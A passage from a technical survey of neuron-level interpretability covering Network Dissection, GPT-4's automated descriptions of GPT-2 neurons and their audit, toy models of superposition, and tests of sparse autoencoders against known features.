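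Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same idea with a score. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the areas above that level. They then compared these areas with the areas labelled for each concept, using a measure called intersection over union:

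IoU = area in both / area in either

They added up the areas over the whole dataset before dividing. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU for some concept was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two areas of equal size pass if they share only about 8% of their area. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

They applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Then they rotated the layer's axes at random, which replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256 without changing the distances between activation patterns. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was smaller. It should have stayed about the same if units were no more meaningful than random directions.

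The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed that a network can work with rotated activations. They retrained AlexNet's upper layers and got 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detected concepts dropped in both.

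The BERT and AlexNet results are easier to reconcile than they look, because annotators judged BERT's directions by ten sentences, while Network Dissection scores a unit over an entire dataset. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for one random mixture of units consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset the mixture matched heads less well than the best single unit did. A random direction's top ten examples can therefore suggest a clear concept even when the direction detects that concept poorly.

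The neurons in AlexNet and BERT also differ. AlexNet applies an activation function to each unit separately, setting negative sums to zero, so mixing the units before that step would change the network's computation. BERT's final-layer neurons are entries in the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to, and no such function acts on them one at a time. In theory, these entries should be no more likely than random directions to carry information. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in practice they do differ from random directions, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of its updates separately for each number.

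The advantage seems to be small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched residual-stream entries between language models and found an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the special axes of such models are in the components that feed the residual stream, and much of the 2026 work on readable neurons studies those components. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore tested neurons in a part of the network where there was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions.

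### Below the highest activations

Even in image networks, where single units do better than random directions, the top examples show only a small part of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, silenced each channel of a 50-layer ImageNet classifier in turn. For every test image, they measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss, and then worked out how much of the total change came from the images that activated the channel most:

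| Images included | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03% of images) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images each mattered nearly nine times as much as an average image, but they were too few to make up much of the total. The effect was somewhat more concentrated in the network's last block of layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of it. The measure adds up improvements and deteriorations without letting them cancel, so tiny changes on thousands of images count towards the total even if they hardly affect the network's answers. This probably makes the effect look more evenly spread than it is.

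Lower activations matter because they often come from a different concept rather than from weaker examples of the same one. One unit in this network activated most strongly for snow and skiing and somewhat less strongly for dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at the top images would miss the dogs. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found more generally that the labels from methods like Network Dissection change with the range of activations those methods examine.

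In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. When they sorted a neuron's activations by the topic of the text, different topics often fell in different ranges, with limited overlap. One neuron in a Llama model was mainly associated with technology news. Articles near its average activation for that topic were about microprocessors, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. If the ranges are reliable, this neuron's top examples are not the best examples of its main topic. However, the topic labels came from a single news dataset, so the ranges might shift with a different collection, as the patterns for neuron 221 did.

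### Several collections and a random baseline

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Their results also support comparing each neuron with random directions, without telling annotators which is which. A practical rule is to assign a neuron a meaning only if the same pattern appears in several dissimilar collections, and appears more clearly than patterns do for random directions. It also makes sense to include examples from the middle of the neuron's activation range.

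Researchers should rank the sentences in each collection separately. For 62% of the combinations of a neuron and two collections, the ten highest activations in one collection were all higher than any activation in the other, so the top ten sentences from a merged collection would all have come from the first.

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose resampling the probing dataset, the set of inputs used to find out what a neuron responds to. In their experiments, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original, allowing repeats, and labelled the neuron afresh each time. They then kept the most frequent labels until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. A long list of labels is a sign that the explanation is unstable. But every resampled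 set comes from the same source, so resampling Quora would probably keep giving "song titles". The method's guarantees also assume that the data are a random sample of the inputs we care about.

A mixed collection helps more. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word, using the Pile, a large collection assembled from many smaller ones. Each set of top examples came from at least two of the smaller collections, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. According to the paper, the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

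The rule can also reject a neuron too quickly, because different patterns may have something less obvious in common. All nine example sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print for neuron 221 contain a proper name. That may well be a coincidence, since names are common in all these collections and this is the kind of pattern readers find after the fact. It is easy to check whether the neuron's activation rises with the number of names in every collection, and whether it rises more than the activation along a random direction does.

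The BERT experiment covered one model and one way of summarising sentences. The researchers looked only informally at two earlier layers, and thought the illusion probably occurred there too. GPT-4 later wrote descriptions of GPT-2's neurons from their top-activating text. Replacing human readers with a language model in this way would not remove the illusion, because the descriptions still depend on which texts the model is given.

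## GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, and an audit of them

Six people could read the top sentences for a few dozen BERT neurons, but a large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to do this work. They published a short description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers can use the score to rank descriptions without reading them, so they need to know what a high score means.

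### Describe, simulate, compare

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons in each. Unlike the BERT neurons in the previous section, they are inside the MLP layers, which feed the residual stream, so there was more reason to expect a single neuron to mean something.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which goes like this for one neuron:

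1. Run 60,000 excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, and each excerpt has 64 of them.)
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with each token listed beside its activation. GPT-4 writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
3. Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which estimates the neuron's activation at every token of some new excerpts.
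4. Calculate the correlation between the estimates and the real activations.

The correlation is the score:

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here a is the real activation at a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens in the new excerpts. The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Doubling every simulated activation leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern of activations right but not their size.

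The new excerpts are usually five more with very high activations and five chosen at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which reuses the method, points out that ten excerpts contain only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small probably includes no strong activation unless the feature is very common. Adding top excerpts solves this problem but makes the test text quite unlike ordinary text.

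Bills and colleagues had a more direct test too, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in detail. It puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measures how much the model's predictions change. It then compares this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with average activation)

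If replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones disturbs the predictions a fifth as much as replacing them with their average, the ablation score is 0.8. Ablation scoring takes far more computing than correlation, so the team mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found an average score of 0.160 across 400 neurons from the published data. OpenAI found that scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply when it tried the method on larger models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, although GPT-4's scores improved when it proposed possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions to fit the results.

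The team also searched for directions that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction's weights so that its activations better matched the simulated ones, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the search adjusted the directions to raise this score, while the neurons were fixed. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the layer's concepts do not line up with its neurons.

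### Sentences chosen to catch mistakes

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited the highest-scoring descriptions. It sampled 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 (0.6% of the total) with scores of at least 0.8.

The audit took each description literally. If a neuron is described as standing for days of the week, its activation should be above zero for every day of the week and for nothing else. The audit used the term Type I error for a neuron that doesn't activate on a string that fits its description, and Type II error for one that activates on a string that doesn't fit.

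To look for silent cases, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. To look for unexpected activations, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. They then calculated two proportions:

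precision = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all fitting strings

recall = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all strings that activate it

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. When the auditors paired neurons with other neurons' descriptions, F1 was 0.00. GPT-4's descriptions therefore contained a good deal of information, but even among the best-scoring neurons, more than a third of the strings that should have activated the neuron did not.

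GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to drastic and major ones. Among 100 descriptions with unexpected activations, Huang and colleagues found at least six where the neuron responded to the opposite of its description. These neurons may well represent a broader concept, such as the size of a change, and GPT-4 described only half of it.

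Most of the unexpected activations had no clear connection to the description, although they often formed a coherent concept of their own. This is what we would expect from polysemantic neurons. GPT-4 based each description on only five top excerpts, and the concept that produces a neuron's highest activations can easily fill all five.

The test was demanding, and its figures don't measure how often the descriptions would fail on ordinary text. It counted any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word mattered as much as a strong one. Recall also depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contains, because each added sentence with an unexpected activation lowers recall.

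Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, which is too close to zero in a sample of this size to count as a negative relationship. Above 0.8, then, a higher score was no sign of a better description. However, all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. A description scoring 0.9 could still be better than one scoring 0.2.

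The auditors also tested groups of neurons, since many neurons in a layer have similar descriptions. They trained a probe to recognise a concept from several neurons at once, and chose those neurons either by their descriptions or at random:

| Neurons given to the probe | F1, chosen by description | F1, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

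With 16 neurons, the descriptions hardly helped. This is probably partly because the probe can combine weak signals from almost any set of neurons, but it also suggests that information about these concepts is spread widely through the layer.

### Why ten excerpts miss the error

A description can score well even when half of it is wrong. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but that GPT-4 describes as "year 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.50 if we test the two years equally often.

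The scoring excerpts would rarely reveal this. The five top excerpts contain "2000", where the simulator is right. Unless one of them happens to mention 2001 as well, the mistake can only show up in the five random excerpts. If a proportion p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For small p this is close to 5p:

| Excerpts that contain "2001" | Chance that five random ones include it |
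|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", it would take 693 random excerpts to have an even chance of finding one.

Even when "2001" appears, the score changes little. Suppose that each top excerpt contains "2000" once, that the neuron activates equally each time, and that the simulator predicts this same activation for both "2000" and "2001". With one "2001" among the 640 tokens, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.91. It falls below 0.8 only when there are at least three.

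The research group EleutherAI gives another example, a neuron that responds to "stop" after "don't". A simulator that marks "stop" in every context can still get a high correlation, because the word is rare in random text. Bills and colleagues knew about this problem, and in their list of contributions they credit Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the descriptions were too broad.

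Mixing top and random excerpts also means that a description could score above average by identifying only the right kind of passage, and not the words that matter in it. Chen measured this effect in the published data, where each neuron's five top excerpts are listed first. A rule that predicts an activation of 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token got an average correlation of 0.227 without using any description. It beat GPT-4's simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule. The effect can't explain scores of 0.8, though, and Chen does not find that the scores rank neurons in the wrong order.

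### Information that is encoded and information that is used

Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron would not explain how the model uses that neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The model might use it to predict that the next word needs a capital letter, or to help count sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases.

Antverg and Belinkov distinguish between encoded and used information. A set of neurons encodes a property, such as tense, if a probe can predict the property from their activations. The model uses this information if changing the activations changes that property in its output. For example, altering neurons that the model uses for tense should turn "makes" into "made", not "prepared".

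In tests on English tense in an early layer of multilingual BERT, the neuron ranking that was best for small probes was less effective at changing the model's predictions than a much simpler ranking. Altering neurons in the order that was best for probes had an effect that levelled off only after the top 150, when 26% of predictions gave the right word in the wrong tense. The simpler method, which ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations for each tense, reached 38% with only 30 neurons.

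GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from activations alone, so they are evidence of encoding at best. High precision and recall would not change that.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

To test for use, Huang and colleagues turned to the interchange intervention, which runs a model on one input while copying part of its internal state from another. They illustrate it with a prompt about years:

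1. Run GPT-2 on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run GPT-2 on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. Leave everything else to run as usual.
3. Look at the model's next word. If it is now 2001, the neuron carries the year that the model uses for its answer. If it is still 2024, copying this neuron was not enough to change the year.

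Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the answer changes to the one that fits the copied activation. Unlike setting a neuron to zero, this method uses a value the neuron actually takes on a similar input, and it tests for a specific new answer, not just any mistake.

The experiments used other tasks, including converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming the capital of a country. Huang and colleagues kept only inputs that GPT-2 XL handled correctly, and made 256 pairs for each task. The concepts in these tasks, such as numbers, verbs and locations, covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of all descriptions.

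They swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones, because GPT-2 might spread a concept over many of them. They ranked neurons by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, by how strongly each neuron preferred the relevant words to other words, or at random. They then swapped between the top 1% and 100% of them:

- On most tasks, neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons.
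- For numbers, the descriptions did better than chance, but much worse than the ranking by word preference.
- In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that most preferred the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect.
- The researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

The 20% is a fairly small part of the layer, but it is still about 1,280 neurons. It also comes from ranking neurons by word preference, so it is not evidence for GPT-4's descriptions. The ranking had an advantage over the descriptions because it used activations on the test inputs, while GPT-4 had described the neurons long before anyone chose the tasks. Random neurons are the fairer comparison, and the descriptions did badly against them too.

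But a neuron could have an accurate description and still fail this test. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for every number and 0 for everything else, so "numbers" describes it perfectly. Its activation is 5 for both "2 miles" and "7 miles", so swapping it changes nothing. Both prompts in a pair contained examples of the same concept, so the test could only detect neurons that distinguish one number from another. A neuron that distinguishes numbers from other words may still be useful to the model, for example in predicting that another number will follow. Testing for such a use would require swapping in activations from prompts without numbers.

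Redundancy also makes a single-neuron swap a hard test to pass. When the researchers copy one activation from the prompt about 2000, the rest of the layer still encodes 2023. Antverg and Belinkov saw the same redundancy when they silenced fifty neurons for Spanish gender with hardly any effect. The failed swaps are good evidence that no neuron controls any of these answers alone, but they don't show that each neuron contributes nothing.

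### An old model, vague words and modest aims

GPT-2 XL was already four years old in 2023, and Huang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other designs. The exact figures probably don't, but there is little reason to think the original method would do better on newer models, since its scores fell as the models it described got larger. The models available to write descriptions have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but a better model helps only if it is given the right evidence. With the same five excerpts, even an excellent model couldn't identify anything the neuron responds to that those excerpts don't show.

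Vague wording may partly excuse the descriptions' errors in the audit. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Someone has to decide what such phrases cover before testing them, and in the audit GPT-3.5 made most of those decisions.

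Vagueness seems to explain only part of the failure. The auditors removed ambiguous sentences, and a simple program can check descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, yet even those descriptions had a precision of only 0.78. The rest had a precision of 0.62. Huang and colleagues argue that if people need special training to interpret the descriptions, it might be better to write them in a programming language. A precise format would make mistakes easier to find but would not prevent them.

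The descriptions could also be meant only as hypotheses. OpenAI called them imperfect, warned that they describe only a correlation, and expected that even high-scoring ones might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Huang and colleagues agree that the descriptions can help researchers explore ideas. If so, the audit mostly confirms what OpenAI had already said.

The descriptions were far better than chance at predicting what activates a neuron, but mostly no better than random selection for choosing which neurons to change in order to alter the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to edit a model, or check it for a dangerous ability, needs descriptions that help identify the neurons that affect its behaviour.

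### Better descriptions since 2023

Lee and colleagues tried four simpler prompt formats for the describing model, such as plain text followed by a list of the words with the highest activations, but these did not help much. The best format raised the average score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions. The formats made no significant difference overall when GPT-4 wrote them, which suggests that the layout of the evidence was not what limited GPT-4's performance.

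Changing the evidence has been more promising. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks in which a language model runs its own experiments. It can propose a description, generate or edit images to test it, look at the neuron's activations and design another test. MAIA could discover that a neuron described as responding to "minor changes" also responds to major ones by testing major changes directly, instead of relying on random examples to include one. In 2026 the company Goodfire used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a language model.

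Oikarinen and Weng instead write the description as a weighted sum of concepts, with weights fitted to the neuron's whole range of activations. For the image unit that responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. On ablation scoring, these sums scored more than three times as high as earlier descriptions of image units. Oikarinen and Weng also use different models for describing and simulating. If the same model did both, it could make the same mistake about a concept in both steps, and the description could still score highly.

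Some newer methods use information about how a unit affects the model's output. In May 2025 Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the units of language models, changed its version of the OpenAI method to also show the describing model which next words the unit promotes. It also instructed the model to write concise descriptions without wording like "phrases related to". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five ways to score descriptions that need less compute, one of which tests the effect of intervening on a unit. According to the paper, this test can explain units that the other methods miss.

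*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to answer three kinds of question about a network: what its internal features respond to, which internal parts affect an output, and which parts of the input affect it. The models were somewhat better at explaining their own internals than those of another model. The training answers about internal and input effects came from interventions, so the training also covers information the network uses. But the answers about features came from an automatic description method, and the models may have learned its mistakes.

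Much of this work describes features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that these features are much easier to describe than neurons. But scoring features instead of neurons does not make the score reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features with different random selections of activating excerpts. In a small language model, the choice of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features under one selection overlapped with the ten highest-scoring under another about as much as expected by chance.

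Rewording a description changed its score far less, so the simulator does respond to what a description means. But a single score depends heavily on which excerpts are in the test. If scores for neurons are similarly unstable, some of the 1,700 GPT-2 neurons that scored above 0.8 did so partly by luck. That would help explain why their scores predicted their audit results so poorly.

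## A small network with more features than neurons

The auditors of GPT-4's descriptions had no list of the concepts that GPT-2 represents, so they could only check each description against more text. With a small enough network, researchers can write the list themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on invented data made from known features to see what happens when a network has more features than neurons to store them in.

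### Compressing and rebuilding

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. In a real model, a feature might be a floppy ear or the name of a particular person. The network compresses the list into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

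x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction in the hidden layer that represents feature i. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the second step measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU turns negative results into zero.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

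L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of different importance and only two hidden numbers to store them in. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are hidden numbers is called superposition. Networks with 80 features and 20 hidden numbers behaved in much the same way.

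### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon, the five directions are 72 degrees apart:

| Feature | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

Someone who looks only at the first coordinate can't tell feature 2 from feature 5, or feature 3 from feature 4. Both coordinates together are enough. Suppose that only feature 2 is active, at full strength, so h is (0.309, 0.951). The network rebuilds the list like this:

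| Feature | Wᵀh | After adding a bias of −0.309 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |

Only the active feature remains in the output, at 69% of its strength. A feature weaker than 0.309 would disappear. Making all five directions about 20% longer and using a bias of −0.447 would output a full-strength feature at exactly 1, but weaker ones would still be too low.

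The code can fail when two features are active. Features 1 and 3 add up to (0.191, 0.588), which is 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the output shows feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the features that are present. When the active features are neighbours, such as 1 and 2, the output shows both at full strength. The network recovers five of the ten possible pairs correctly and produces a false feature for the other five.

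Sparsity matters because it makes such collisions rare:

| Chance that each feature is active | Exactly one active | Two or more active |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 81% |
| 10% | 33% | 8% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% |

### Why the ReLU makes the difference

Without the ReLU, storing extra features never pays. For that case, Elhage and colleagues write the loss roughly as

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

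The first sum is the loss from features that the network stores weakly or not at all. The second is interference, the loss from directions that overlap. With five equally important features, storing two at right angles and ignoring the other three gives a total loss of 3. The pentagon reduces the first sum to zero, but its overlaps raise the second to 7.5. Shortening the directions lowers the pentagon's total to 3 at best, which is no better than storing only two features.

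The ReLU removes negative overlaps without adding error, and a negative bias removes small positive ones. If we count only inputs with a single feature at full strength, the pentagon with a bias of −0.309 now has a total squared error of 5 × 0.309² = 0.48. Two dedicated directions without a bias still have an error of 3.

A network with two features and one hidden number can store only the first feature, only the second, or both as +1 and −1, though it then can't represent both at once. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, the best option changed abruptly, both in their calculations and in trained networks. They thought the neat geometry was probably at least partly peculiar to these toy models, and said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

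### When the axes mean something

Which features look alike on the first coordinate depends on how training happened to orient the pentagon. If we rotate every direction by 18 degrees, the first coordinate for the five features becomes 0.951, 0, −0.951, −0.588 and 0.588, and features 2 and 5 no longer look alike. The network's output doesn't change, because it depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them. Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something, such as an activation function, makes the axes special. By that standard, the first coordinate would not count as a polysemantic neuron, and the BERT entries that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested would not count as neurons either.

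In another version of the model, the hidden layer has a ReLU too:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This ruins the pentagon. Feature 4 becomes (0, 0) and vanishes, while feature 5 becomes (0.309, 0), which looks like a faint feature 1. The network now has to use positive activations. For example, it could store three features in two neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
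| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.707 | 0.707 |

With a bias of −0.707, the network recovers any one active feature without the others, but at only 29% of its strength. Neuron 1 responds to A and C, and neuron 2 to B and C. Both neurons are polysemantic, and this time the orientation isn't arbitrary, because rotating the code would change what the ReLU removes. Sharing neurons also weakens features more here than in the pentagon, since there are no negative overlaps to discard. In the trained networks, some neurons represented one feature and others several, and sharing became more common as the features became sparser.

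### Shared neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used sparse probing, which means they trained probes to detect each of more than 100 features from only k neurons, and they varied k. In early layers, many features needed several neurons. Neurons that helped detect a phrase like "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but their sum picked out the right phrase well. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broader properties, such as text being in French.

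The early layers fit the toy model well because there are a great many specific phrases, and few occur at the same point in a text. But the evidence is indirect, since nobody knows how many features these models have. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats the two as separate ideas. For example, the mixtures P = 2A + B and Q = A + 2B from the section on class selectivity both respond to cats and dogs, but they store only two features in two units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the polysemantic neurons in early image models to ordinary and mostly fixable problems.

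### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store its features as overlapping directions, reading its neurons one at a time won't reveal them. We would need to find the directions themselves, without a list of features to start from. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, which resembles the toy model in reverse. It takes the crowded activations x and expands them into a much longer list z with few active entries:

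z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are called latents. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The standard version is trained to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards keeping the latents at or near zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Other versions limit the number of active latents directly. For the pentagon, the ideal result would be five latents whose directions match those of the five features.

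Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* how the use of sparse autoencoders spread from small models, where researchers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terms, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In their own experiments on Google's two-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, the autoencoder expands 2,304 activations into 73,728 latents.

But training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations with few latents, not for finding the features the model uses. In an ordinary model, we can't check whether the latents match those features.

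### Autoencoders tested on known features

Korznikov and colleagues checked this on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the data was made. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction, meaning the two were less than 37 degrees apart.

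They compared recovery with explained variance, the usual measure of rebuilding:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9%. Recovery was therefore possible, even though overlaps from 19 other active features blur the reading of any one feature by nearly half its typical strength.

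In a more realistic test, some features were much more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The most common 9% of features in this dataset account for nearly 60% of the times a feature is active, so an autoencoder can rebuild most of the data while missing nearly all the rare features. This makes it poorly suited to finding rare but dangerous behaviours.

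Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* more like language. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, like "golden retriever", can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active. The autoencoders had 4,096 latents because in practice an autoencoder probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

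They matched each latent to its closest feature and scored how well the latent's activity predicted the feature's, using the F1 measure from the audit of GPT-4's descriptions. The best kind, called Matryoshka, peaked at about 0.88. Simple probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations, but the probes had the large advantage of being trained with the correct labels.

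Matching Pursuit was the kind that rebuilt the activations best, but it was poor at identifying features. It chooses a latent, then subtracts that latent's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose but its match with the true features got worse. Its extra flexibility apparently let it use accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the data.

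These datasets suit autoencoders in that every feature is a direction, but an autoencoder with too few latents can reduce its error by mixing features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this difficulty as part of the problem to solve, because autoencoders for real models have it too.

### Testing the scores

Researchers can't compute recovery on a real model, so they compare autoencoders using substitute measures, many of them from a suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested three of these measures on artificial data. He trained 35 autoencoders and added a perfect one, whose latents were the first 4,096 true features with exactly the right activations. A good measure should rank the perfect one first and the others by how closely their directions match those of the true features.

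Sparse probing did reasonably well. On most of the tasks involving features the autoencoders could be expected to learn, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the autoencoders' true quality. But it had trouble telling good autoencoders apart. When probes used 16 latents to detect one feature, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99%, even though their directions matched the true directions to very different degrees.

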